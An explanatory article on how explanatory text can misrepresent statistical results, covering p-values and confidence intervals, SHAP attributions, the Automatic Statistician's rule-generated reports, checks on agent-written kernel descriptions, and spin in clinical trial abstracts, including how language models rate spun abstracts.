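# Explanatory text that misrepresents statistical results, and how to check it

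## What it means for a text to misrepresent a result

A statistical result usually comes with a text that explains it. Scientific papers have a discussion section, lenders send rejected applicants a letter with reasons, and analysis software adds paragraphs of prose to its charts. Here, a result is the output of any computation, such as an average difference between two groups or a prediction about one person, and the narrative is the text that explains it. A person may write the narrative, a program may fill in a template, or a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) may generate it. A narrative misrepresents a result when it leads readers to believe something that the computation does not support.

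Computing a result and writing about it are often separate steps, so the text can make claims that the result doesn't support. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes systems in which one model makes predictions and a separate model writes the explanations. In one such system, a model learned to choose actions in a game, and its designers trained a second model to imitate explanations that human players had given. That training rewards resemblance to human explanations, whatever the reasons for the first model's choices. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) write in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that this kind of text generator comes with "no faithfulness guarantee". A researcher who runs a test and then writes a paragraph about it is in much the same position. Nothing in the act of writing rules out a false claim, so the safeguard has to be either a constraint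 on how the text is written or a later check.

### From data to reader

Getting from data to a reader's belief takes four steps. An analyst fits a model to the data, a procedure condenses the model's output into a numerical summary, a writer turns the summary into text, and a reader forms a belief from the text. Any one of these steps can go wrong even when the other three are done correctly.

Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. They were safer in the records because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. An accurate text about that model would still mislead a doctor who used it to decide whom to treat first. The numerical summary can also fail to match the model. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents models in which only one input matters for a given prediction,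 yet a popular importance score gives that input exactly zero. Readers can also misunderstand a result that an author has reported correctly. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals, and found widespread errors in all of these groups.

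A text misrepresents a result when its prose does not accurately describe the statistical summary. Recognising this takes some knowledge of what conclusions the numbers can support.

### Estimates, p-values and confidence intervals

In a trial that compares the recovery times of two groups of patients, the estimate is the effect size that agrees best with the data, say a difference of three days. The p-value measures how unusual the data would be if there were no effect. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it using a test statistic, which measures the distance between the data and what the model predicts. The p-value is the probability that this distance would be at least as large as the one observed if every assumption of the model were correct, including the assumption of no effect. By convention, researchers call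 a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less. A 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that would each give a p-value above 0.05 if tested. Over many studies with valid assumptions, 95% of such intervals contain the true effect.

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that an effect is absent. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives two possible reasons for such a value. There may be no meaningful difference, or there may be one that the study had too few subjects or too much variability to detect. The confidence interval helps to distinguish the two. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), a study of how language models report statistics, includes a constructed example of each. A sample of 120 gave a difference of −0.001 in a similarity score, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.004. A sample of 24 gave a difference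 of −0.072, with an interval from −0.171 to 0.024. Both intervals include zero. Suppose that differences smaller than 0.05 are too small to matter. The larger sample's interval then excludes every difference that would matter, so its result is an informative null. The smaller sample's interval is compatible with both no difference and a drop more than three times the threshold, so its result is an underpowered null. Power is the probability, before a study begins, that it will detect an effect of a given size.

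Readers cannot distinguish these situations from the p-value alone. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, argues that a p-value of 0.245 can accompany a conclusive result or an inconclusive one. The paper's example is an imagined comparison of red deer's heart rates while walking and while rutting, in which differences below 10 beats a minute are unimportant. Under the usual normal approximation, a difference of 2 beats with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 5.4 gives that p-value, and so does a difference of 8 beats with an interval from −5.5 to 21.5.

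A verdict is a writer's statement of whether the evidence supports a hypothesis. To reach a verdict from a confidence interval, the analyst needs a decision rule, ideally one fixed in advance. Equivalence testing, which Tomek and colleagues recommend, supplies such a rule for null results. The analyst names the smallest effect that would matter in either direction and declares any effect negligible only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within those bounds. People may disagree about the bounds, but stating them at least allows others to criticize them.

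Published articles often present a non-significant finding as the absence of an effect. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 articles from ten psychology journals, all of which discussed a non-significant finding. It estimates that between 76% and 85% of such articles make this claim, while only 4% to 8% explicitly raise the possibility that the effect existed and the study missed it. Phrases such as "the groups were similar" counted as claims of no effect, so the 76% to 85% estimate includes some loose wording as well as flat errors. The way a result is reported also affects how readers interpret it. In research on Australian students that Lytsy and colleagues review, 39% read a non-significant result as "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

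### Feature attributions and SHAP values

Another kind of summary explains a single prediction from a model. A bank's model may combine dozens of inputs to estimate the risk that an applicant will not repay, and the applicant may want to know which inputs mattered. A feature attribution gives a number for each input, showing how much it raised or lowered the prediction.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced a widely used version, SHAP values. They borrowed the underlying formula from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Let $F$ be the set of all $M$ inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the average prediction given only the inputs in a subset $S$. The SHAP value of input $i$ is

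$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the average prediction when input $i$ joins the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. The SHAP value is therefore the change that input $i$ makes, averaged over every order of revealing the inputs.

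Two inputs are enough to see the arithmetic. Suppose a model predicts the risk of default from the length of the loan and the applicant's account balance. The average prediction is 0.30 given neither input, 0.50 given the length alone, 0.41 given the balance alone and 0.65 given both. Loan length adds 0.20 when it comes first and 0.24 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.22. Account balance adds 0.11 or 0.15, which averages to 0.13. In either order the two steps cover the whole distance of 0.35 from 0.30 to 0.65, and so must their averages. The same holds for any number of inputs:

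$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction and $\phi_0$ is the base value, the average prediction when no inputs are known. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that SHAP values are the only attributions of this additive form that satisfy local accuracy and two other conditions. The first is that a missing input receives zero, and the second is that an input's attribution does not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

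### One loan and five faults

A fuller version of the invented loan model also uses the applicant's credit history and several other inputs. For one applicant it gives these figures:

| Part of the prediction | Risk of default |
|---|---|
| Base value | 0.30 |
| Loan length | +0.22 |
| Account balance | +0.13 |
| Credit history | −0.05 |
| All other inputs together | +0.10 |
| Predicted risk | 0.70 |

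A reader could rebuild the table from this faithful description of it: "The model predicts a 0.70 risk of default for the applicant, compared with an average of 0.30. The length of the loan raised the prediction by 0.22, the account balance by 0.13 and the other inputs together by 0.10, while the credit history lowered it by 0.05."

The simplest misrepresentation is a false number, sign or order, as in "The account balance raised the risk most, and the credit history raised it further." In the table, loan length has a larger value than account balance, and credit history has a minus sign, so anyone who compares the sentence with the table will find both errors.

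An unsupported verdict is a conclusion stronger than the figures justify. "The analysis confirms that this applicant will default" presents a risk of 0.70 as a certainty, although three in ten such applicants would repay if the risk estimate is accurate. A research paper makes the same mistake when it states "there is no effect" after a non-significant test with a wide interval. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, a 2025 guide, recommends wording that takes the interval into account. For its example, with a p-value of 0.12 and an interval from −0.10 to 0.35, it suggests saying that the interval includes values that could still be of practical importance.

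A text can mislead by selection, making only true statements but leaving out important results. Suppose a text correctly says, "The applicant's credit history lowered the predicted risk." A reader who sees nothing else may think that the model predicted a low risk overall. Comparing the sentence with the table will not reveal the problem, so a checker has to start from the table and look for large values that the text left out.

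A tone shift changes the emphasis or mood of a text but leaves every factual claim as it was. The figures in this example are all correct: "Alarmingly, the predicted risk soars from an average of 0.30 to 0.70, with a hefty 0.22 from the length of the loan, another 0.13 from the account balance and 0.10 from the other inputs, while the credit history claws back a mere 0.05." Balani and Panda make the same distinction when they classify reports. They count a change as a factual shift if it alters the substantive conclusion, and as a tone-only shift if it keeps the conclusion but makes the language more positive or more negative than a neutral restatement.

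A text can misrepresent a result by adding a cause that the computation did not supply. "The length of the loan raised the risk because people who borrow for longer often lose their jobs before the end" may be true of some borrowers, but the table contains no evidence for or against it. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), most attribution methods measure associations, which can be read as causal effects only under assumptions that studies rarely state and the data even more rarely satisfy. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) proposes checking generated narratives of SHAP tables by comparing each input's stated rank, sign and value with the table. It assesses the added reasons separately because the table can neither confirm nor refute them.

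### Faithfulness, plausibility and intent

Faithfulness is how well a narrative agrees with the computation it describes, and plausibility is how believable readers find it. The remark about lost jobs makes the account of the loan decision more plausible but no more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse the two qualities. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. The judge may be worse off with a convincing but unfaithful explanation than with any other combination of the two qualities. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds utility, or whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as a third quality that has to be measured separately.

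Jacovi and Goldberg also object to measuring faithfulness by how well people perform with an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions without learning anything about how the model reached its answer. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. This argument is strong for an opaque model but weaker for a narrative about a published table, because readers can check the narrative against the figures. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, and they ask researchers to measure how faithful it is and for which inputs.

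Neither quality depends on the writer's motive. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to please their users may, "deliberately or not", end up with "misleading but plausible explanations". He compares them to admissions staff whose talk of "leadership" or "originality" disguises discrimination. The same false sentence can come from a slip, a misunderstanding or a wish to persuade. Comparing the text with the result shows that they disagree, but not why. Even a long run of errors in one direction does not prove intent. Murphy and colleagues think the most obvious explanation for their findings is that psychologists sincerely believe non-significance to mean no effect. Showing deliberate distortion requires other evidence, such as the instructions the writer received.

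### From the table to the model

A narrative can match every figure in a SHAP table and still misdescribe the model. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that a narrative that agrees with the table agrees with the model only if the table is faithful to the model. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that for SHAP values the most consequential one is often what it means for an input to be absent.

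SHAP values depend on how the calculation handles inputs it treats as unknown. Suppose a model outputs 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else, half of all applicants own a home, and exactly the homeowners have home insurance. Insurance is also an input, but the model doesn't use it. One version of SHAP averages the model's output over applicants who share the known inputs. Knowing that an applicant has insurance then implies ownership and raises the average prediction from 0.5 to 1, so for a homeowner, ownership and insurance each get a SHAP value of 0.25. Another version fills in the unknown input at random from all applicants, regardless of the known input. Ownership then gets 0.5 and insurance gets 0. Both results are correct by their own definitions, but if a writer reports from the first that insurance raised the prediction by 0.25, most readers will wrongly believe that the model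 used insurance.

The difficulty extends well beyond this toy case. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for moderately rich classes of model, such as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The paper advises users to define the question concretely, for instance whether a shorter loan would have lowered this applicant's predicted risk. Running the model again with altered inputs can then answer it better than an attribution can.

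## The Automatic Statistician: reports written from the model's formula

A program can write a narrative by fixed rules that derive each sentence from the fitted model's formula, so that no sentence can contradict the formula. Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues built such a program, called Automatic Bayesian Covariance Discovery (ABCD), and described it in *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models* (2014). It is part of a wider project called the Automatic Statistician. Given a series of measurements over time, ABCD searches for a model, translates the model into English and produces a report with charts.

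### Kernels

An ordinary regression assumes one family of curves, such as straight lines, and estimates its coefficients. ABCD uses Gaussian processes, which assign probabilities to whole curves. The heights of the curve at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution, and observing some of those heights changes the probabilities of the rest. A Gaussian process has a mean, which ABCD sets to zero, and a kernel $k(x,x')$, which is the covariance between the curve's heights at $x$ and $x'$.

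The kernel determines what sort of curve is likely. *How to build an automatic statistician*, a set of lecture slides by Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues (2014), starts from a line $f(x)=mx$ whose slope $m$ is unknown, with mean 0 and variance 1. The heights at two points are $mx$ and $mx'$, so their covariance is $xx'$, and the kernel $k(x,x')=xx'$ represents straight lines through the origin. The kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2}$ is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones, so it produces smooth curves with no fixed shape over long distances.

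ABCD has five base kernels: white noise (WN), constant (C), linear (LIN), squared exponential (SE), which gives smooth curves, and periodic (PER). It combines them by addition and multiplication. Adding two kernels corresponds to adding two independent curves. Multiplying SE by PER gives a repeating pattern whose shape drifts over time. A changepoint operator lets one kernel give way to another at some date:

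$$k(x,x')=s(x)\,s(x')\,k_1(x,x')+[1-s(x)]\,[1-s(x')]\,k_2(x,x')$$

Here $s$ is a switch that fades from 1 to 0 around the date, so $k_1$ applies before it and $k_2$ after it.

### The search for a formula

The search begins with white noise alone. In each round the program tries many small changes to the current formula. It may add a base kernel to some part of it, multiply a part by a base kernel, swap one base kernel for another or insert a changepoint. For each candidate it tunes the numerical parameters, such as the length of a period, to make the data as probable as possible. It then scores the candidate by the Bayesian information criterion:

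$$\mathrm{BIC}(M)=-2\log p(D\mid M)+|M|\log n$$

$p(D\mid M)$ is the probability density of the data $D$ under the model $M$, averaged over all the model's curves. $|M|$ is the number of kernel parameters, and $n$ is the number of observations. Lower scores are better. With 100 observations, each extra parameter adds 4.6 to the score, so it has to raise $\log p(D\mid M)$ by more than 2.3 to lower the score overall.

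The best candidate in each round becomes the starting point of the next. Lloyd and colleagues show a search on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii that starts from one smooth kernel, adds a periodic one, multiplies the sum by another smooth kernel and then adds one more. This greedy search follows only the best option in each round, so it can miss a better formula that builds on a candidate it rejected. Steinruecken, Smith and colleagues (2019) accept this limitation in *The Automatic Statistician*, a later account of the project, as long as the search finds a good and interpretable model in reasonable time.

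### From formula to sentence

Translation relies on two properties of kernels. A sum of kernels corresponds to a sum of curves, so the program can describe each term separately. Within a product, each kernel modifies the rest in a consistent way, much as an adjective modifies a noun. Multiplying by LIN is equivalent to multiplying the curve by a straight line, which makes its swings grow or shrink steadily. Multiplying by SE removes the correlation between distant points. Lloyd and colleagues could therefore give most kernels two stock phrases:

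| Kernel | As the noun | As a modifier |
|---|---|---|
| WN | uncorrelated noise | none |
| C | constant | none |
| SE | smooth function | whose shape changes smoothly |
| PER | periodic function | modulated by a periodic function |
| LIN | linear function | with linearly varying amplitude |
| Switch $s$ (or its reverse) | none | which applies until (or from) a date |

Suppose the search returns this formula:

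$$\mathrm{LIN}+\mathrm{SE}+\mathrm{LIN}\times(\mathrm{SE}\times\mathrm{PER}+\mathrm{WN})$$

The program first multiplies out the brackets to get a sum of products:

$$\mathrm{LIN}+\mathrm{SE}+\mathrm{SE}\times\mathrm{PER}\times\mathrm{LIN}+\mathrm{WN}\times\mathrm{LIN}$$

Next it looks for products it can simplify. Two SE kernels multiplied together make a single SE kernel with different parameters, a constant factor only rescales the kernel it multiplies, and noise multiplied by SE is still noise. None of these rules applies here.

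The program then turns each product into a noun phrase, using a fixed order of preference to choose which kernel becomes the noun. In $\mathrm{SE}\times\mathrm{PER}\times\mathrm{LIN}$, PER ranks first, so the noun is "periodic function". SE can go before the noun as "approximately". LIN goes after it as "with linearly varying amplitude", or "increasing" instead of "varying" if the fitted amplitude rises. The program also inserts the fitted period. If the period is one year and the amplitude rises, the result begins "an approximately periodic function with a period of 1.0 years" and ends "with linearly increasing amplitude".

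That phrase comes from a report on monthly numbers of international airline passengers, mostly from the 1950s. The multiplied-out formula is the one ABCD chose for that data. The report describes the other terms as "a linearly increasing function", "a smooth function" and "uncorrelated noise with linearly increasing standard deviation". In plainer words, air travel grew, and so did its yearly seasonal swings and its irregular variation.

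The report then describes each component in turn. The program orders them by how much each reduces the error in predicting data points left out of the fit. The rising line alone accounts for 85.4% of the variance. The yearly pattern brings the total to 98.5% and cuts the average prediction error from 34.03 to 12.44. The smooth function lowers the error to 9.10, and adding the noise doesn't change it. The report also includes a stock warning that components which hardly reduce the error may be noise or artefacts of the search.

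Another report covers estimates of the sun's brightness from 1610 to 2011. ABCD found a cycle of 10.8 years that applies until 1643 and from 1716 onwards, with a constant in between. Astronomers call this gap the Maunder minimum, a period from 1645 to 1715 when sunspots were extremely rare. Lloyd and colleagues wrote a caption by hand for an extract from this report and put the gap in the 16th century, before the data begin. Steinruecken and colleagues reprinted the extract five years later and repeated the mistake. The program copied the dates in the report's text from the fitted changepoints, and they were correct to within two years.

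### What the rules guarantee

If the table of phrases is right and the code applies it properly, every sentence agrees with the chosen kernel. A checker can therefore examine the table and code once to cover every report the program writes. Free-form text from a language model has to be checked each time, because each new narrative may contain a new error.

Some of the phrases are more exact than others. Multiplying a kernel by LIN exactly describes a curve multiplied by a straight line. "Modulated by a periodic function" is true in a weaker sense. The product of kernels has the same covariances as a curve multiplied by an independent periodic curve, but the two are different random functions. Few readers of a report would care about this difference, but someone had to decide which English phrase was close enough.

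The guarantee also depends on excluding models that are hard to describe. Earlier work had used the rational quadratic kernel, which can capture a long-term trend and short-term variation in a single component. Lloyd and colleagues removed it, partly because such a component is "difficult to describe simply". They also subtracted constants from the usual linear and periodic kernels. Otherwise a product such as $(\mathrm{PER}+\mathrm{C})\times(\mathrm{LIN}+\mathrm{C})$ would expand into four functions, each needing its own phrase in the report.

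These choices could make predictions worse, as Steinruecken and colleagues acknowledge, but the loss of accuracy seems to have been modest. Lloyd and colleagues tested two versions of ABCD on 13 time series, training on the first 90% of each and predicting the rest. The version that favoured simple descriptions did somewhat worse than the version that favoured accuracy, though both generally did better than the seven other methods tested.

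### What the rules leave open

A sentence can describe the formula accurately even when the formula fits the data badly. Lloyd and colleagues also gave the solar data to Eureqa, a program that searches for equations. It returned a constant plus a product of sine waves, which missed the two most interesting features of the data, the 11-year cycle and the Maunder minimum. A faithful description of that equation would omit both, and readers could not tell from the wording that anything was missing.

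Users of the project's website soon ran into related problems. Gelman (2014), a statistician, uploaded a survey of households in Bangladesh whose wells contained arsenic. The outcome was whether each household was willing to switch to a neighbour's safer well. The website's prototype could fit only linear models, which are a poor choice for a yes-or-no outcome, and it kept only the arsenic level as a predictor. Gelman's own textbook analysis had also included the distance to the other well and the respondent's education. Gelman thought the result reasonable for a linear model and found the text "mostly transparent", meaning that it was usually clear which computation a sentence was based on. But the file had 6,498 rows, while the textbook's data had 3,020, and Gelman wondered whether it contained the data twice.

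A reader of Gelman's blog had a worse result with the same survey. The website treated the last column of a file as the outcome, and this reader had added a column of case numbers at the end. The program therefore produced a report on how to predict a household's case number from its arsenic level and other characteristics. The model was useless, but the rules translated it into text that looked much like any other report. The reader discussed the report's charts and error figures in a comment, and withdrew the comment only after someone else noticed the mistake.

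Gelman also worried that the program wrote in the first person, with phrases such as "I have compared". He could easily imagine a researcher pasting whole passages into a paper without reading them.

Readers may also take a phrase to mean something different from the formula. The "smooth function" in the airline report has a typical lengthscale of 8.1 months, so it can change direction several times in a decade, whereas many people would take "smooth" to mean a gentle trend. Lloyd and colleagues used their "best judgement" to set the parameters for refinements such as "a rapidly varying smooth function", and suggested that future work might learn them from expert statisticians. Their experiments measured prediction error and did not test what readers understood. Steinruecken and colleagues describe a study in which people preferred ABCD's extrapolations to those of two other methods, and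 drew extrapolations similar to ABCD's when asked to continue a series themselves. This is evidence about the curves, but it leaves open whether the sentences convey them. Steinruecken and colleagues also note that interpretability is not straightforward to measure.

Fixed rules can still produce misleading reports if the person who writes them is dishonest. A company that wants its sales reports to look good could have the program write "a linearly increasing function" for a rising line and "a linear function" for a falling one. Every sentence would be true of the formula, but the template would be selective, telling readers about growth and never about decline. Comparing any single report with its formula would reveal no false statement, so a checker would have to read the rules or compare reports on rising and falling data.

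### Testing the model

To deal with bad fits, the project tested the model as well as describing it. According to the lecture slides *The Automatic Statistician* (Ghahramani, Lloyd and colleagues, 2015), the system runs several checks on whether the data match the model's assumptions. These include posterior predictive checks, which compare the real data with data simulated from the fitted model, and tests on the residuals, the differences between the data and the fitted curve. The results can go into a section of the report on the model's weaknesses.

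Lloyd and Ghahramani developed a more general check in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*. Their test searches a large class of smooth functions for the one whose average differs most between real and simulated data. This removes the usual need to decide in advance which feature of the data to compare, such as the largest value or the spread. The peaks and troughs of the function it finds, called the witness function, show where the model puts too much or too little probability. The test also gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the data came from the fitted model.

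They applied the test to the same 13 time series, fitting the model to half of each series and testing it on the other half. Linear regression failed on 11. After a correction for running many tests, ABCD failed on four: internet traffic, radio, unemployment and wages. The unemployment data have outliers that recur at similar points. ABCD assumes normally distributed noise, so it estimated a large variance at those points, although the data there were not normally distributed. A sentence about the noise there could match the formula exactly and still misdescribe unemployment.

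Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Lloyd and Ghahramani show this with 66 measurements the astronomer Simon Newcomb made to determine the speed of light. They deliberately fitted a normal distribution that ignored two outliers. The test gave a p-value of about 0.5, even though the model explained those two points very poorly. They defend this as a compromise, because a test sensitive to every kind of discrepancy would have little power to detect any of them.

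### Kernels written as free programs

A fixed grammar limits the search to formulas that someone has already written phrases for. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (Suwandi, Yin and Murphy, 2026) removes that restriction. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run code by themselves, write the kernels, and these can be almost any function in Python. In 12 paired comparisons on standard test functions, this open search beat a search limited to combinations of known kernels 11 times, with about 8% less prediction error.

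But a freely written program may not be a valid kernel. A valid kernel can never imply a negative variance, and checking a few inputs does not prove this for all of them. Among unrestricted kernels that passed numerical checks on random inputs, between 22% and 58% failed at other scales or with a different number of inputs. Suwandi and colleagues therefore let the agents write only components, which a trusted program assembles by rules that preserve validity, so the resulting kernels are mathematically valid provided that the components behave consistently. The descriptions have no similar guarantee, because there is no list of parts to which anyone could attach phrases.

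Before submitting code, each agent must register a description of the kernel's mathematical form, the closest known kernel and the behaviour it expects. This happens before the kernel's parameters are tuned, so the registration records what the agent intended. After tuning, Suwandi and colleagues froze the program, condensed the registration into a short report and checked each claim against the frozen version.

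One of these checks overturned the main claim. The kernel, meant for forecasting monthly records of atmospheric gases, adds 36 sinusoids, or regular waves, to a standard smooth kernel. The agent had registered the sinusoids as an annual cycle. In the frozen program their frequencies run from 0.021 to 0.143 cycles per record, but an annual cycle would need between 25 and 47 cycles per record. The fastest wave takes seven times the length of the record to complete one cycle, and the slowest takes 47 times.

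The agent had confused a period with a frequency. One year is about 0.029 of a 35-year record, so a wave with a period of 0.029 repeats every year. The agent used 0.029 as the frequency instead, which gives 0.029 cycles in 35 years, or one cycle in about 1,200 years. Tuning did not correct the mistake, and within any one record the sinusoids act as a slow trend.

The kernel still forecast well, with the lowest average error on the validation data and first place among 58 candidates on the records of two chlorofluorocarbons, gases whose concentrations rose and then declined. The registered description was also plausible, since carbon dioxide, one of the gases used in the search, rises and falls with the seasons. A reader who knew only the description and the forecasting scores could reasonably have credited the kernel's success to an annual cycle that it does not contain. In ABCD, by contrast,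 the program copies the fitted period into the sentence. A programmer could still get the units wrong when writing that rule, but the error would affect every report with a periodic component and would be easier to notice.

Other registrations were wrong in less dramatic ways. For a kernel that Suwandi and colleagues call dual warp–fold, the agent had expected repetition at several scales and special behaviour near the boundaries, but the tuned version only makes similar values more likely at points mirrored around the middle of each input's range.

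Even an accurate reading of the code can mislead. A kernel for predicting the speed of enzyme reactions contains features for temperature and acidity, which both matter in chemistry, but tuning gave these features such small weights that they have almost no effect. Suwandi and colleagues tested this by drawing 100 random points, changing one input at a time and using the kernel to calculate the correlation between the original and altered points, a measure of their similarity. The correlation was 1.000000 at every point for both temperature and acidity. They conclude that the kernel shows little sensitivity to the two inputs in these tests, but do not claim that it ignores them everywhere.

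## Spin in reports of clinical trials

Human authors also write accounts that their results do not support, and medical researchers have measured how often this happens. They usually study randomized controlled trials, in which investigators randomly assign patients to a new treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo. Before a trial starts, the investigators should name a primary outcome, the main measure they will use to judge the treatment. They also record secondary outcomes and may analyse subgroups of patients. Spin is wording that makes the treatment look better than the result for the primary outcome supports.

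### How often authors use it

*Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) examines reports of trials whose primary outcome was not significant. It defines spin as ways of reporting that, "whatever their motive", highlight a benefit despite such a result or distract readers from it, so the people appraising the reports had to judge only the text. Of 616 trial reports published in December 2006, 72 met the inclusion criteria, which included a non-significant result for a clearly identified primary outcome. Two people appraised each report with a standard form.

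They found spin in the conclusions of 42 of the 72 abstracts, or 58%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 70%. In 17 abstracts the conclusions dealt only with the treatment's effectiveness. Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019), in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, found a similar pattern in 93 trials:

| Part of the report | Boutron and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
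|---|---|---|
| Title | 18% | 11% |
| Abstract, results | 38% | 41% |
| Abstract, conclusions | 58% | 48% |
| Main text, results | 29% | 38% |
| Main text, discussion | 43% | 38% |
| Main text, conclusions | 50% | 54% |

These are percentages of trials with a non-significant primary outcome, so they do not mean that half of all trial reports contain spin.

In both samples, spin was more common in the abstract's conclusions than in the discussion. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a language model to rate the strength of each article's main claim across disciplines. Similarly, claims outside the social sciences and humanities tended to be stronger in abstracts and conclusions than in discussions. Many readers see only the abstract. Clinicians are 2.4 times as likely to read an abstract as a full article, according to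 research cited in *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

### The commonest devices

Suppose that patients taking a new migraine drug have 2.4 fewer headache days a month than before, and patients taking a placebo have 2.0 fewer. The difference of 0.4 days is the primary outcome, and its 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 1.3. An author who wanted the drug to look effective could write any of these sentences:

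- "The drug significantly improved sleep." This moves attention to a secondary outcome.
- "The drug was effective in women under 40." This reports a favourable subgroup in place of the whole trial.
- "Patients taking the drug had 2.4 fewer headache days than before (p < 0.001)." This compares the patients with their earlier selves and leaves out the placebo group, which improved almost as much.
- "The drug showed an encouraging trend towards fewer headaches." This is optimistic language about a non-significant result.
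- "The drug was as effective as standard treatment." An author could write this after a second trial, against an existing drug, had failed to find a significant difference.

The first three sentences can all be true, but they mislead through selective reporting. The more outcomes a trial records, the more an author has to choose from. If a drug does nothing and the investigators test ten independent secondary outcomes at the 5% level, the chance that at least one is significant is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The fourth sentence is mostly a matter of tone. The last sentence's claim of equivalence is unsupported because equivalence needs its own test.

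Khan and colleagues found that the results sections of abstracts emphasized significant secondary outcomes in 14% of trials, subgroups in 11% and changes within one group in 9%. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) covers 71 trials of treatments for a blood cancer. Optimistic language was the most common form of spin, appearing in 28% of the trials, while 17% emphasized secondary outcomes. Of the 25 trials with any spin, 11 combined several forms.

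### The SPIIN trial

Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, ran a randomized trial called SPIIN to test whether spin changes what clinicians believe. They took 30 published abstracts of cancer trials, all with a non-significant primary outcome and spin in the conclusion, and rewrote each one without spin. According to the registration record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact of "Spin" on the Interpretation of Results of Randomized Trials*, one researcher rewrote each abstract to within 25 words of its original length, and a second checked it. The team also removed author and journal names and replaced drug names with labels such as "treatment A".

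Of 300 clinicians, half then read one abstract with spin and half read one without. They knew they were taking part in a survey about interpreting abstracts, but not what it was meant to test. Each rated how likely treatment A was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

The average rating was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The difference was 0.71 points (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35, p = 0.030), so the effect could be anything from almost nothing to more than a point. The investigators had planned the sample to detect a difference of one point. Both averages are well below the middle of the scale, so spin made doubtful clinicians somewhat less doubtful but did not convince them that the treatments worked. Clinicians who read spun abstracts also rated the trials 0.59 points lower for rigour, so some of them may have noticed that something was wrong.

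Accounts of SPIIN contain small errors. Its abstract gives the interval for the difference in rigour as −1.13 to 0.05, which includes zero and so contradicts the reported p-value of 0.034. An interval centred on the difference of −0.59 should end at −0.05, so a minus sign is missing. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017) repeated the wrong number in their review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*. *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, a news story in The ASCO Post, described the abstracts with spin as the rewritten ones, but they were the originals.

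A more serious problem is that the versions without spin were not entirely neutral. Yun and colleagues reproduce one pair, about a breast cancer trial with 400 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast the disease progressed in the two groups, was 0.92, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 26% lower rate of progression under treatment A to a 14% higher one. The original conclusion called treatment A "at least as effective" as the comparator, and the rewritten one called it "not more effective". The second phrase nearly presents a non-significant result as proof of no benefit. Some of the 0.71 points may therefore come from rewritten abstracts that were too negative.

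Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on the readers and the text. Physiotherapists rated treatments 1.8 points higher when the abstracts contained spin, with an interval from 0.8 to 2.8. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) tested patients and caregivers. For stories about late-stage trials, the average rating was 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without. But overstated conclusions hardly affected primary care physicians who read abstracts with clearly reported primary outcomes. The difference was 0.07 points, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.42, which excludes a difference of half a point.

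### Language models as readers

Yun and colleagues gave the SPIIN abstracts to 22 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama from 2023 and 2024 and several models specialized in medicine. Each model answered the same question about benefit as the clinicians for all 60 abstracts. On average, the models rated a treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin, compared with 0.71 points for the clinicians. The difference ranged from 1.24 to 6.05 points across models, and for 21 of the 22 it exceeded the upper limit of the clinicians' confidence interval.

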